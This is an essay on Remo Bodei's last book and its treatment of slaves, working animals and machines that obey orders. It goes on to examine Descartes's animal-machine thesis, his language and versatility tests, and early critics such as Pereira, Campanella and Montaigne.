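# Remo Bodei on the Domination of Animals and Descartes's Animal-Machine

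## Bodei's book and the place of animals in it

*Dominio e sottomissione* ("Domination and Submission") is the last book by the Italian historian of philosophy Remo Bodei (1938-2019). Il Mulino published it in 2019 with the subtitle *Schiavi, animali, macchine, Intelligenza Artificiale* (slaves, animals, machines, artificial intelligence). Bodei traces the unequal relation between those who command and those who obey, from the slaves of ancient Greece to computers that learn. He discusses animals at separate points in the book rather than in a continuous history of human power over them. Sometimes he means living creatures such as dogs and horses, and sometimes he uses animals only as a metaphor for something inside human beings. Comparing Bodei with René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher associated with the thesis that animals are machines, requires sorting these passages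 first.

### Origin and thesis

Bodei started out in German idealism and later wrote on Augustine, aesthetics, the history of science and technology, and the passions, as Rigotti recalls in *Remo Bodei ha lasciato andare la gomena della vita* (2019). His last book returns to the beginning of that career. In its introduction, he called it a project he had "cultivated for decades, periodically abandoned and resumed", a remark quoted at the start of Sapienza Università di Roma's synopsis of the book, *Dominio e sottomissione* (2025). He began it in the 1970s, according to Arces (2020) in *Metamorfosi di un rapporto di potere asimmetrico*, a review for a journal of Roman law. At that time he planned to study subordination between human beings, starting from a single chapter of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, on lordship and servitude. In 2007 he published an article on the "prehistory" of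 the relation between lord and servant. He gathered an enormous amount of material and gave it a finished form only late in life, by which time his approach had changed.

In Hegel's chapter, two people fight because each wants the other to recognise him as free. The one who is ready to die becomes the lord, and the one who gives in to save his life becomes the servant. Animality enters Bodei's project here, because people have traditionally regarded clinging to life no matter what as the animal part of a human being. According to Bodei (2022) in *Dominio y sometimiento*, Pepa Linares's Spanish translation of the book, for many ages willingness to risk one's life decided who deserved freedom and who deserved to serve. Those who were willing to take the risk could make their existence into a political and self-governing life, which he calls by the Greek word *bios*. Those who preferred survival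 had to content themselves with *zoe*, bare biological life of the kind animals have.

Bodei reports this picture without endorsing it. He calls it heroic, sacrificial and fundamentally aristocratic, as Borsari notes in *Natura e animalità* (2020), an article on nature and animality in the book. The picture also fits ancient slavery badly, because some people cannot have been enslaved through their own cowardice. Fussi (2020), in *La schiavitù e la sua giustificazione*, points out that war enslaved women who had not fought, and that slavery passed to children who had never had the chance to choose anything.

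The project grew from this beginning into a thesis about machines. Bodei holds that domination has moved over the long run from slaves to machines, because machines took over first the hardest physical effort and then the most absorbing mental effort. For centuries the most ingenious machines did no useful work. Ancient engineers built wooden doves that flew on compressed hot air and metal statues that played instruments, to amuse and unsettle people. Bodei dates the change to the water mill with a vertical wheel, towards the end of the Roman republic. It was the first automatic device with a direct economic purpose, and it spared slave women from grinding grain by hand. Much later Galileo gave mechanics its theory. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz then prepared the move from physical to mental work with what he called blind thoughts, which is reasoning with symbols without attending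 to what they mean. A machine can take over this kind of reasoning because it doesn't require attention to meaning.

Bodei writes that the first Industrial Revolution practically ended slavery by making it economically useless, yet he also cites the 2018 Global Slavery Index, which estimates that 40.3 million people are still in slavery. According to the Sapienza Università di Roma synopsis, he also notes that new textile machinery made work on cotton plantations in the United States even more gruelling for a time. His thesis is therefore about what machines made possible in the long run, and doesn't imply that each new machine freed someone.

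### Method and limits

Bodei tells this story through what he calls exemplary situations, which are deliberately discontinuous and set next to each other with a technique he likens to film montage. He moves from the Greek battlefield to the sixteenth-century Spanish debates about the peoples of the Americas, then to Haiti, Hegel and the factory. Placing two relations of power side by side lets the reader see the changes between them. He acknowledges that this method leaves things out. Notions such as freedom or labour are too large to treat whole, so he trims some of their sides and fits the pieces together like inlay work. Close analysis also has to stop somewhere, and he borrows Pascal's example of a town that dissolves, as one comes nearer, into houses, tiles, leaves, ants and the legs of ants.

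Bodei also limits the book geographically. It covers only "Western" culture (the quotation marks are his), because Aristotle's doctrine of natural slavery had a hold on that culture for millennia. He grants that slavery elsewhere took forms that did not always involve brutality or forced labour. The same limit applies to his discussion of animals, which concerns a Greek, Christian and European inheritance and does not support conclusions about how people in other parts of the world have lived with animals or thought about them.

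Bodei left gaps in his montage on purpose, so when he passes over a topic, it does not mean he thought it unimportant.

### Logos, animality and animals

Bodei's discussion here relies mostly on two words. One is *logos*, which is Greek for both speech and reason. Fussi explains it through the contrast in Aristotle's *Politics* between logos and mere voice. Other social animals have a voice, but logos lets human beings grasp what is good or bad, useful or harmful, and tell one another about it. This ability lets them build cities that aim at justice.

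In the tradition that Bodei studies, logos separates humans from one another as well as from other animals. People with full reason and will could claim the right to command, while those who supposedly lacked full logos were seen as stuck halfway to humanity and unable to govern themselves. In the later chapters, logos, which once marked out masters, has a place in devices outside any living body. Fondazione Pirelli's *Slaves or masters?*, a short notice in English, gives the question that Bodei asks in his first pages, a play on the opening of John's Gospel: what will happen to us if the Word became a machine and not flesh?

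The other word, *animality* (*animalità*), is easy to misread. Bodei uses it mainly for the human instinct of self-preservation and the drives that go with it. When he asks whether people can ever leave animality behind, he is asking about their fear of death and their aggression towards others. He also discusses animals of other species, but a claim about human animality does not automatically apply to them. Somebody might think, for example, that human beings should master their animality and also treat horses gently.

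There is also an intermediate usage, in which "animal" is a rank that one group of people assigns to another, and real animals serve only as the bottom of the scale. Bodei writes that philosophical theories relegated certain human beings to near-animality and tied them to an unchanging nature, while those who held the theories placed themselves in history, politics and civilisation. He quotes John Locke, the English philosopher of liberty, for the view that some men are further from other men than from some animals.

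Borsari, following Bodei, notes that the Greek word *zoon*, which translators give as "animal", covered every animate being except plants, including demons, gods, the stars and even the universe as a whole. So when Aristotle called man a rational *zoon*, he placed humans in a very wide family of living things. Modern readers who take the phrase to mean "beast with reason added" see a harsher opposition between humans and beasts than the Greek contains.

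### Where animals appear

Bodei observes on the first page that bees, termites and ants live in rigid hierarchies, yet one never sees animals work for others beyond what evolution has fixed. In his account, when nomadic life was ending and war had grown out of hunting and occasional clashes, humans stopped killing and eating their enemies and enslaved them for economic ends. Fussi opens her own essay with the same contrast in terms of force, saying that no animal has to do work it would not do by nature, whereas humans can compel other humans to live as mere means.

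If slavery began at some point in history, even if the date is vague, and has no counterpart in the hive, then nobody can defend it as one more case of a natural order in which some creatures serve others. The comparison is rather favourable to animals, which have ranks but no masters. But Bodei is comparing what animals do among themselves with what humans do among themselves, which leaves out the horse pulling a plough. That horse is doing work it did not evolve to do, because another species forces it to. Bodei does not name that relation on the first page, and working animals appear only in later passages.

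How much room those passages take is visible from the plan of the book. The headings below are translations from the Spanish edition.

| Part | Chapters | Headings with a bearing on animals or animality |
|---|---|---|
| War and Slavery | 1-3 | "The Hunting of Man" (ch. 1); "Abandoning Animality" (ch. 2) |
| Freedom, Animality, Dignity | 4-7 | "The Re-animalization of Man" (ch. 5); "Animality and Humanity" (title of ch. 6) |
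| The Civilization of Machines | 8-11 | "The Understanding of Orders" (ch. 8); "Breeding Human Livestock" (ch. 10) |
| And the Word Became Machine | 12-13 | none |
| The Anchor and the Hawser | 14-16 | none |

(There is a small disagreement about the number of parts. Arces counts six in the Italian edition. Rigotti calls the part on time the fifth and last, which agrees with the Spanish contents, so six is probably a slip.)

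Most of these headings are about people. The hunted creature in chapter 1 is a man, and the livestock in chapter 10 are slaves on American plantations. "Abandoning Animality" opens the chapter on commanding and obeying, where Bodei describes the Greek belief that a free man has raised himself above the impulses he shares with other animals. The Greeks thought the slave had not done this, and Arces summarises their view of a slave's life as abject, unworthy of memory and closer to the life of animals. "Re-animalization", in chapter 5, is the prospect that consumers whose material wants are all satisfied will return to an animal state.

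Chapter 6, the only one with animality in its title, takes up pages 197 to 212 of a 408-page Italian edition. Bodei begins the chapter with the old alliance between logos and *polemos*, the Greek for war, and ends it with the hope that reason will welcome what it used to exclude. In between, he asks whether human beings can free themselves from their animality at all. He describes humankind as an animal harmful to all other living beings, and asks whether we still need to guarantee ourselves absolute dominion over them. These are his most direct remarks on the domination of animals, but they occupy only a few pages of a chapter mainly about human animality.

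Bodei's readers have divided their attention much as he does. Rigotti lists the power of humans over animals among the forms of domination in the book, alongside that of men over women and of people over machines. But in *Dominio e sottomissione*, a discussion that takes its title from the book, Baccelli covered natural slavery, Henry tools and Tomasello digital technology (Baccelli, Henry and Tomasello 2021). Borsari is the commentator who made animality his theme.

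The table of contents names only two thinkers, Aristotle and Galileo, so Descartes has no chapter or subheading of his own. He may still matter to the book, since Hegel and Leibniz have no heading either and the book is hard to imagine without them. But the contents do rule out a section built around the animal-machine, the thesis that animal bodies work like automata without a thinking soul. The commentators do not show how Bodei treats the thesis either. Marzano (2020), in *La corazza protettiva della dignità*, an essay on Bodei's chapter about dignity, contrasts Descartes with Nietzsche, but the comparison is her own and concerns the control of the emotions.

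The heading closest to Descartes's subject is "The Understanding of Orders", in the chapter that runs from ancient mechanics to Galileo. It comes between a heading on marvels against nature and one on a new and more powerful kind of cunning. Animals matter in this part of the argument because of the work they do. Before anyone could command nature through mathematics, a master who wanted a field ploughed or a load moved depended on helpers that could follow orders, which in Bodei's account were slaves and animals.

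## Slaves, working animals and machines that carry out orders

Bodei's pairing of slaves with working animals goes back to the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle says there that a household needs instruments to live, some lifeless and some living. For a helmsman, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the lookout is a living one. He considers a slave a living instrument too, ranked above the others because he uses them.

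Aristotle mentions animals alongside slaves several times. He quotes the poet Hesiod's advice to get a house, a wife and an ox for the plough, and explains that an ox takes the place of a slave for the poor. Later he writes that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way, since both give bodily help with the necessities of life. He also thinks that tame animals are better off under human rule because it keeps them safe. In a passage that Fussi quotes from Bodei's book, Aristotle treats war as a way of acquiring things, to be used against animals and against people who were born to be ruled but refuse.

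Aristotle does distinguish slaves from working animals. In his account, a natural slave shares in reason enough to perceive it but does not have it, whereas other animals do not perceive it at all and serve by following their feelings. Christiaens (2018) points out in *Aristotle’s Anthropological Machine and Slavery* that Aristotle acknowledges slaves are human yet keeps stressing how close they are to animals. Nature is supposed to give slaves strong bodies for menial work and free men an upright posture, but Aristotle admits that it often fails to, so the body is not a reliable sign of who is a slave. In a phrase that Arces picks out, Bodei compares nature here to a bad doctor who sometimes gets the doses wrong.

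### The shuttles and the soap jar

Aristotle also imagines a world in which every instrument could do its work on command, or by sensing in advance what to do. People said this of the statues of Daedalus and of the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which went into the assembly of the gods by themselves. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre in the same way, master builders would need no assistants and masters no slaves. Fussi takes this as a fantasy that Aristotle never expected to come true. Baccelli (2020), in *Libertà nel lavoro e lavoro asservito*, agrees, and adds that by 1880 the French socialist Paul Lafargue thought machines had made the dream possible.

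Aristotle's imaginary shuttle, however, moves without a hand to push it and does so in response to an order or in anticipation of one. A power loom moves by itself but does not respond to orders, so Lafargue's machines met only half of the description. This matters for the last part of Bodei's story.

Bodei suggests that Aristotle may have found the idea in *The Beasts*, a comedy by Crates of Athens, who wrote a generation before Aristophanes. The play includes a dialogue about utensils that come when called. According to Rigotti's account of Bodei's book, the bread will knead itself, the fish will grill itself, the aqueduct will bring hot water, and the soap jar will arrive at once with the sponge and the sandals. Arces is struck by how much this resembles home automation. It also closely resembles Aristotle's passage, but Aristotle names Daedalus and Hephaestus, not Crates, so the borrowing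 remains a conjecture.

In another surviving fragment of the play, the beasts of the title tell people to boil cabbages and roast fish, but to keep their hands off the beasts themselves. Crates's comedy thus included both a household that runs without slaves and animals that ask people to leave them alone. Only the household bears on Aristotle's argument. He imagines a shuttle replacing the weaver but doesn't mention a plough that might replace the ox.

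### Slaves beside dogs and horses

In his introduction, Bodei bases the comparison between slaves and animals on one ability, understanding orders. Masters thought slaves had this ability, like dogs and horses, but lacked the talent and will to lead a life of their own. This made slaves useful to their masters, who could justify using them by their supposed lack of will.

In the introduction, Bodei writes that masters could not completely deny the humanity of slaves, so they defined them through opposite categories. In modern terms, it was as if slaves were links in a chain joining the animal to the human, the body to the soul and the object to the person. The slave is therefore the intermediate figure and the animal is at one end of the chain, although the word order of the book's subtitle may suggest that animals come between slaves and machines.

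Aristotle's own analogies place the slave nearer the lower end. He compares the master's relation to the slave with the soul's relation to the body, which Fussi takes to imply that the slave would be inert matter until the master's soul gave it life. Rigotti mentions a later version by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, in which the master moves the slave's body. A body that moves at someone else's will is already rather like a machine, even without a comparison to animals.

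Bodei brings in animals when he discusses energy. He had covered this three years before the book in *Automatismi del pensiero umano e macchine calcolatrici*, an article on calculating machines. Mondo Digitale's *Editoriale* (2016) introduces it as a search for the conceptual roots of computing. The article's pages on mechanics go through much the same stages as the headings of chapter 8 of the book, from the cunning of machines to a mechanics that has become "rational", so they are a good guide to what Bodei meant by "the understanding of orders".

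According to the article, some ancient machines multiplied the effort of humans or animals and were socially useful. The others ran on compressed air, counterweights or pulleys, and most of them remained toys or marvels. The ancient world could put to productive use only sources of energy that could obey orders and, "to some extent", understand them, namely slaves and domestic animals. Bodei calls the other forces of nature "mute and deaf". Sapienza Università di Roma reports that the book makes the same claim, with Galileo as the turning point.

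Bodei's claim is too strong for ancient work as a whole, since merchant ships relied on wind, which cannot take orders, but it fits milling, ploughing and hauling better. In a passage that Fussi quotes, he also gives a non-technical explanation for the lack of machines. Armies went to war partly to get workers who did not have to be paid beyond their keep, so there was little interest in building machines to replace them. The two explanations are compatible. People needed better mechanics if the obstacle was that natural forces could not take orders, but better mechanics might have changed little if the obstacle was cheap captive labour.

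Historians have also grown wary of the question itself. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, an article from Stanford, says classicists used to study the problem of "technological stagnation in antiquity" and judged the evidence by the models of technological development current at the time.

### From cunning to calculation

The Greek word *mechane*, from which "machine" descends, at first meant cunning, deceit or artifice, as it already does in the *Iliad*. The word came to cover machines because for a long time nobody could explain how they worked. A lever lifts an enormous weight with little effort, and a wedge splits a tree trunk, as if the weaker party had cheated the stronger. Bodei compares this with the sophists' trick of making the weaker argument defeat the stronger.

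Bodei finds the theory behind this attitude in the *Mechanics*, a Greek treatise which scholars long attributed to Aristotle, as some still do. According to the treatise, nature always takes the same course, while what is useful to people keeps changing. People therefore sometimes have to act against nature or beyond it (*para physin* can mean either), and the skill that helps them do so is *mechane*. Mechanics did not belong to physics, which dealt with what happens according to nature. It also had low social standing. Builders could not design machines by calculation alone and had to rely on trial and error, and educated people looked down on the craft. Bodei repeats a story that Archimedes was ashamed of having built machines.

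In this scheme, an animal is a more natural helper than a lever. An ox responds to a voice or a goad, so nobody needs to trick it. Animals also supplied ancient engineers with materials. The catapults that Bodei describes stored energy in the twisted sinews of oxen or horses.

The watermill that spared slave women from grinding is Bodei's exception, because it ran on a river, which understands nothing. The article dates it to the imperial age, later than the book does. According to a text from the Fondazione Micheletti, which follows the historian Marc Bloch, the Romans knew the water wheel, but it became widespread only after the year 1000. Water power was therefore available for most of the millennium in between, yet relatively few people used it. This favours Bodei's social explanation over his technical one, at least for milling.

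Wonder remained the main business of mechanics even in the Renaissance. In 1508 Leonardo designed a watermill for a villa in Milan to drive automata that made sounds. Bodei gives Galileo the credit for seeing that people command nature by obeying it and cannot simply make a fool of it. Galileo compared four quantities: the weight to move, the force applied, the distance and the speed. Whatever a machine gains in one of them it loses in another. In modern notation, for an ideal lever or pulley,

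force × distance moved by the force = weight × distance moved by the weight.

If a porter uses a machine to lift a load with a tenth of the force it would take directly, his hands must travel ten metres for every metre the load rises, so the load moves at a tenth of their speed. Because the reduction in force is matched by a proportional reduction in distance and speed, mechanics is no longer seen as working against nature.

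Bodei therefore explains the benefit of a machine by its lower cost. In his summary, the cunning now consists in sparing human and animal energy by using much cheaper means. Sapienza Università di Roma's synopsis adds that because engineers could work out in advance what a machine would do, people came to regard reason itself as something inside the machine.

Galileo's treatise *Le mecaniche* gives the animal a different role from the one in this summary. A man can fill a bucket, carry it and empty it in the right place. Galileo writes that a horse has the strength for this but not the reason, so the mechanic must build a device that makes up for what the horse lacks and needs only its force. This saves money because a river costs almost nothing and a horse costs much less to keep than the many men whose strength it matches. Galileo therefore groups the horse with the river, as a cheap source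 of force that replaces human effort, and no longer with the slave, as a helper that understands.

Mechanics replaced working animals in some jobs and gave them new ones. A watermill can spare an ox, but a well-designed hoist or mill also lets a horse do jobs that once needed people, and horses went on turning mills and hauling loads for centuries after Galileo. Bodei's account fits the declining need to understand orders better than it fits a declining need for animals. After Galileo, a working animal no longer had to understand much, because the machine around it did more to direct its strength.

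### Blind thoughts

Galileo's machines saved muscular effort, but Bodei does not count them as intelligent. To explain machines that are, he turns to Leibniz's blind thoughts, in which people reason about something without picturing it. People can easily picture a square or a hexagon, but nobody can picture a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. They can still reason about it correctly. Descartes had already used the example, and Leibniz took it as evidence against Descartes's view that the soul is always conscious of its thinking. Algebra uses many blind thoughts. A letter can represent any number, and someone who follows the rules can reach the right answer without imagining any quantity.

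Bodei's main example of a machine that took over such thinking is Leibniz's own calculator. Pascal's calculator of 1642 could only add and subtract. Leibniz's, which he conceived in 1672 and finished in 1694, could also multiply and divide. It had a rotating drum with nine ridges of graduated length, which engaged a toothed wheel. The wheel's position preserved the digit, so the machine could multiply by adding the same number repeatedly. Bodei calls this a kind of mechanical memory. He describes the whole device as a transfer of the mind's weightless blind thoughts into heavy, visible matter.

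Leibniz approved less of blind thoughts in ethics. He believed that when the intellect has nothing definite in view, the will loses direction and people act like parrots, a condition he called psittacism. The parrot is an example of an animal that utters more than it understands, unlike the dog and the horse, which were examples of animals that understand more than they can express.

In Bodei's account, orders become important again with computers that learn. A waterwheel needs only a river, but a device with artificial intelligence can take an instruction and sometimes anticipate it. Aristotle imagined tools that could do this, but the power loom could not. Arces reports Bodei's view that such technology tends to end the separation between logos and making, and with it the Aristotelian model in which a slave simply submits to a lord.

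Bodei also fears that the roles might be reversed. In a passage Baccelli quotes, he asks whether man will become merely the *organon*, the arm that carries out the decisions of an artificial logos and an artificial *bouletikon*. *Organon* is Aristotle's word for an instrument, and *bouletikon* is his word for the faculty of deliberation, which he says slaves lack altogether. Humans would then be in the position Aristotle gave the slave. Animals, which at first shared the slave's position, have no part in this reversal.

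In another passage that Baccelli quotes, Bodei writes that people still differ from machines in that they are creative and have consciousness in Descartes's sense, not just the kind of knowledge found in blind thoughts. In that passage he doesn't discuss where a horse would belong, though Descartes himself denied reason to animals.

### Whether obedience requires reason

Fussi argues that Aristotle cannot justify the violence slaves suffer if he recognises them as fully human. If he ranks their nature low enough to justify it, his account conflicts with the abilities their work requires. Even listening to an order and understanding it, the ability on which Bodei's comparison depends, takes a form of rationality that a mere living body would not have. Some slaves were teachers and were more educated than their masters. Aristotle even allows that a master can be friends with a slave, though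 only with the slave as a human being. Because friendship for him involves mutual, conscious goodwill, Fussi concludes that a possible friend cannot be an instrument.

She does not extend the objection to animals, but Bodei puts dogs and horses in the same sentence as slaves, so the extension is hard to avoid. If understanding an order requires reason, and a dog understands orders, then a dog has some reason, and logos no longer separates humans from all other animals.

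Aristotle could reply that a dog doesn't understand orders in the same sense as a slave. He says that animals serve by following their feelings, and in Christiaens's reading their voices are also immediate reactions to what happens to them, so a dog cannot help crying out when someone hits it. An ox might stop at a shout only because a jab from the goad used to follow. On this view, "understanding orders" covers two different abilities, and the comparison with dogs and horses was unfair to slaves from the start because it reduced what they did to what an ox does.

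The reply is convincing for the ox but less so for a sheepdog, which can follow a whistle but still has to work out how to bring back a stray ewe. Bodei's phrase "to some extent" allows for such differences of degree. So does the argument he takes from the writer Elias Canetti, as Borsari reports it, that command must be older than language because dogs know it.

Leibniz's calculator carries out instructions correctly but understands nothing, so obedience by itself is poor evidence of reason. This does little to weaken Fussi's case for the slave, which also relies on teaching and friendship, but it does weaken any case for the dog based only on how well it obeys.

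Aristotle's account of friendship gives working animals no protection either. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that there is no friendship with a horse or an ox, nor with a slave as a slave, but only with the slave as a human being. Fussi defends the slave by showing that he has the reason Aristotle denied him. An objection to the way people use oxen would need another basis, such as their capacity to suffer. Aristotle grants them this capacity when he says that animals use their voices to signal pain and pleasure, but in the *Politics* he does not treat it as a reason to limit how people use them.

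## Descartes's animal-machine and its early critics

Aristotle held that animals can feel but not reason, and the scholastics, the university philosophers who followed him, agreed. They thought that a sheep flees a wolf because its "sensitive soul" lets it perceive the wolf, and that humans have a rational soul as well. Descartes denied that animals have even a sensitive soul. In part five of his *Discourse on Method* (1637) he argued that an animal is nothing more than the machinery of its body, and he was still defending this view in letters of 1649, the year before he died. Later writers called the thesis the "animal-machine", an expression Descartes never used.

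### A body without a soul

Descartes's argument starts with physiology. In the *Discourse* he summarises a treatise he had withheld from publication, in which he imagined God making a human body out of ordinary matter, with no soul, only a fire in the heart like the heat that builds up in damp hay. Blood entering the heart of such a body swells with the heat, which shuts the valves behind it and opens the ones ahead. The finest parts of the blood, which he calls animal spirits, rise to the brain, then flow through the nerves into the muscles and move them. Descartes thinks all this follows from the arrangement of the organs as strictly as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. He also mentions that severed heads go on moving and biting the ground for a while.

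Descartes credited the English physician William Harvey with discovering the circulation of the blood, but wrongly rejected Harvey's view that the heart drives blood out by contracting. Henríquez (2010), in *Importancia de la distinción cartesiana entre el hombre y los animales*, concedes that mechanism failed to explain living things. Even so, Descartes opened the way to modern physiology by separating soul from life, which the scholastics had joined.

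Commentators tend to hurry past the physiology to reach the more famous tests of reason. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, considers this a mistake, because the scholastics already agreed that animals lack reason. Proving it again would not have moved them. Descartes had to show that matter alone could do the work of the sensitive soul, and then drop that soul as superfluous. Newman reconstructs the whole case as an argument from probability:

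1. Mechanical causes are enough to explain everything animals do, except behaviour that looks reasoned.
2. Mechanical causes are also the best explanation of the animal behaviour that looks reasoned.
3. We should not keep entities that explain nothing.
4. So animals have no souls, and therefore no consciousness.

### Two tests

Descartes supports step 2 with a comparison to machines. He writes that if somebody built a machine with the organs and appearance of a monkey, we could not tell it from a real monkey, but we could tell a machine in human shape from a real human, however well it imitated us.

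Such a machine would fail a test of language. It might utter suitable words, asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out when you touch it in another. But it could not arrange words in different ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human being can. It would also fail a test of versatility. Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He considers it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as reason lets us do.

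Descartes thinks animals fail both tests, and he tries to answer the obvious objections. He argues that a lack of speech organs cannot explain why animals do not talk, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words, while people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own. He also denies that animals merely have less reason than we do. Some animals learn more easily than others of their species, as some people do, so if their souls resembled ours, the best parrot or monkey ought to talk at least as well as the slowest child. He compares animals that do one thing better than people and most other things worse to a clock, which keeps time more accurately than we can.

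Most commentators take Descartes's tests to reveal whether a creature has reason. On this reading, Descartes must hold that no machine could imitate certain kinds of human behaviour, and critics answer that he badly underestimated machines. Newman defends him by reading the tests as purely negative, so that failing them shows that a piece of behaviour does not come from reason, but passing them would not show that it does. Newman's reading fits the letters poorly, because Descartes, in *Correspondence*, calls speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", and a certain sign ought to count when it is present as well as when it is missing.

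The versatility test has fewer defenders. In *Sensibilità e automatismo negli animali-macchina cartesiani*, Marcialis (2011) reports the Descartes scholar Margaret Wilson's view that the test was so problematic that Descartes later gave it up. In his letters on animals, he does rely mainly on language.

### The magpie

In November 1646 Descartes restated the language test for William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle, an exiled English royalist known for training horses. A creature shows that its body contains a thinking soul only if it produces words or other signs that are relevant to whatever comes up and do not express a passion. He says "other signs" to include deaf people. He requires relevance to exclude parrots but not mad people, whose talk has a subject even when it does not follow reason.

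The condition about passions excludes trained animals. Descartes's example is a magpie taught to say hello to its mistress when it sees her coming. If the trainer gave it a titbit every time, the word expresses the bird's wish to eat, though a visitor might take it for a greeting. On Descartes's physiology, the sight of the woman starts motions in the bird's nerves and brain that continue into its throat muscles, without requiring any thought about her.

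If a magpie says hello and its mistress replies that it is nearly midnight and asks why it is still awake, the magpie can only say hello again. A child who had learned to say hello could find other words to answer her. Descartes likewise explains everything that people teach dogs, horses and monkeys to do as an expression of fear, hope or joy.

A child might also say "please" only to get a biscuit. Descartes could answer that the child goes on to talk about things unrelated to biscuits, and that no animal has done anything comparable. Infants are harder for him because they cannot talk at all, an objection that Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher, raised in 1649. Descartes replied that he credits infants with minds because they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to show any certain sign of thought. He therefore applies the test to species rather than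 to individuals, so an infant passes because other humans talk.

### Thought, feeling and use

"Animal-machine" can refer to three claims: that animals do not think, that they do not feel, and that humans may therefore use them as they like. Descartes clearly held that animals do not think, though he became less confident that he could prove it. In 1641 he described his reasons as very strong and said he had seen no serious objection to them. In February 1649 he told More that nobody can prove that animals think or that they don't, "since the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts", and he asked only which view was more probable.

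Descartes also considered immortality. He told Newcastle that if animals thought as we do, they would have immortal souls as we do. There is no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, he argued, and nobody can believe it of oysters and sponges. Daisie and Michael Radner, whose work Marcialis discusses, reject this argument as a fallacy. It does seem weak, because Descartes himself notices large differences in how well animals learn, and someone who holds that dogs think could use such differences to exclude sponges.

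Scholars disagree about whether Descartes also denied that animals feel. He told More that he was speaking of thought, not of life or sensation. He allowed animals life, which he took to be simply the heat of the heart, and sensation, in so far as it depends on a bodily organ. He also wrote freely about their anger, fear and hunger. In 1978 John Cottingham argued from such passages that the traditional picture of Descartes was wrong. As Marcialis summarizes his case, being an automaton does not rule out feeling, and a creature that does not think might still have sensations below the level of reflective awareness. Stephen Gaukroger came to a similar conclusion from Descartes's account of vision, in which a body without a mind can take in information and represent it.

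Marcialis defends the older reading, that the animal-machine feels nothing, and so does Newman. The structure of Descartes's philosophy supports their reading. He recognises two kinds of created substance, minds that think and bodies that extend in space and move. In a letter of 1642 he describes pain as a confused perception belonging to a mind that is really united to a body, and adds that an angel in a human body would perceive the motions in it without having sensations like ours. According to Descartes, a dog has such motions but no mind to perceive them. Behaviour that looks like fear or joy does not show that the dog feels anything either, because he tells Newcastle that the movements belonging to our passions do not depend on thought even in us.

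Part of the disagreement is about words. Katherine Morris, another scholar in Marcialis's survey, calls Descartes's animals "sentient machines", arguing that sensibility in the seventeenth century meant responding to stimuli. Everyone can accept that his animals are sentient in this sense. But Cottingham's reading requires an awareness that is neither thought nor motion, and it is difficult to see how that could fit into Descartes's philosophy. His animals therefore probably do not feel in the sense that a blow hurts them.

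Descartes wrote little about the use of animals. He told More that his opinion was not so much hard on animals as kind to human beings, because it clears them of "even a suspicion of crime" when they eat or kill animals. He made an exception for people given to the superstitions of Pythagoras, whose followers avoided meat because they believed souls passed between humans and animals. He also dissected living animals.

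Descartes's remark to More goes further than his arguments allow. If animals lack thought but can still suffer, killing them may still be wrong. If they cannot suffer, the case that people who kill them are innocent is much stronger. But Descartes had admitted in the same letter that he could not prove that animals lack thought, and if that thesis is only probable, some suspicion of wrongdoing remains.

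People who blame Descartes for the modern treatment of nature usually quote part six of the *Discourse*, where he hopes that a practical philosophy will make us "as it were, the masters and possessors of nature". The passage is about fire, water, air, the stars and the other bodies around us, and it includes animals only among those other bodies. Descartes wants people to understand all these bodies as well as artisans understand their crafts, mainly for the sake of health. On a more restrained reading, "as it were" means that humans have a right to use nature but God still owns it. This reading fits Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), where he says that people can put all things to some use but that God is unlikely to have made everything for them alone.

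In the letter to Newcastle, Descartes does not base his denial of thought to animals on the common belief that humans have "absolute dominion" over them. He says that some animals are stronger than we are, and that some may have a natural cunning that can deceive the shrewdest people. But even the restrained reading, which gives humans only a right to use animals, would protect animals little, because that right still permits a great deal if they cannot suffer.

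### Pereira's earlier version

Before Descartes, the Spanish physician Gómez Pereira had already denied in *Antoniana Margarita* (1554) that animals feel. Muratori (2015), in *Between Machinery and Rationality*, traces his argument to a difficulty in Aristotle, who allowed many animals imagination but no reason, although imagination seems to shade into thinking. Pereira argued that if animals felt as we do, a dog would have to recognise its master as a friend and another person as an enemy, which would already be a mental judgement, whatever philosophers called the faculty behind it. The dog would also have to grasp general ideas, and its soul would be indivisible and immortal like ours. Pereira considered these results absurd and concluded that the dog does not feel.

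His second argument was based on cruelty. He described at length how people exhaust beasts of burden and torment animals for sport. If the animals really felt this, he thought, nobody could go on believing that nature is kind. But his descriptions are vivid enough to weaken his argument, because a reader who is more certain that a beaten mule suffers than that nature is kind will conclude that nature is not kind.

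The Italian philosopher Tommaso Campanella had an answer to the argument from thought. He wrote that thinkers who deny animals sensation do so because they fear having to grant them a free mind like the human one. Campanella considered this fear groundless. He granted animals feeling, memory and even "a thousand syllogisms", but still believed that the human mind was very different from the sense animals share with us.

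Descartes denied having read Pereira. Unlike Pereira's, his case rests on physiology and speech, but both men link feeling to thinking. Descartes tells More that human sensation includes thought, so anyone who attributes the same sensation to animals must also attribute thought to them. Muratori argues that this link is the common origin of the belief in rational animals and the belief in animal automata, since both try to solve the same problem. People who cannot find a firm boundary between feeling and reason may end up attributing both to animals, or neither.

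### Montaigne and Gassendi

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne had credited animals with both. In his *Apology for Raymond Sebond* he argued that we must infer similar faculties from similar results. People know that their own minds are at work when they make something, so he saw no reason to attribute similar work by animals to the blind compulsion of nature.

Descartes rejects the assumption that people's actions always come from thought. We often walk or eat without thinking about it, and when we fall we put out our hands even if we have resolved not to. Sleepwalkers are said to swim across rivers that would drown them if awake. The same movement can therefore have two different causes, so Montaigne cannot infer thought from the movement alone. Newman illustrates this with a row of dominoes, in which the last piece falls the same way whether a person or a lever tipped the first.

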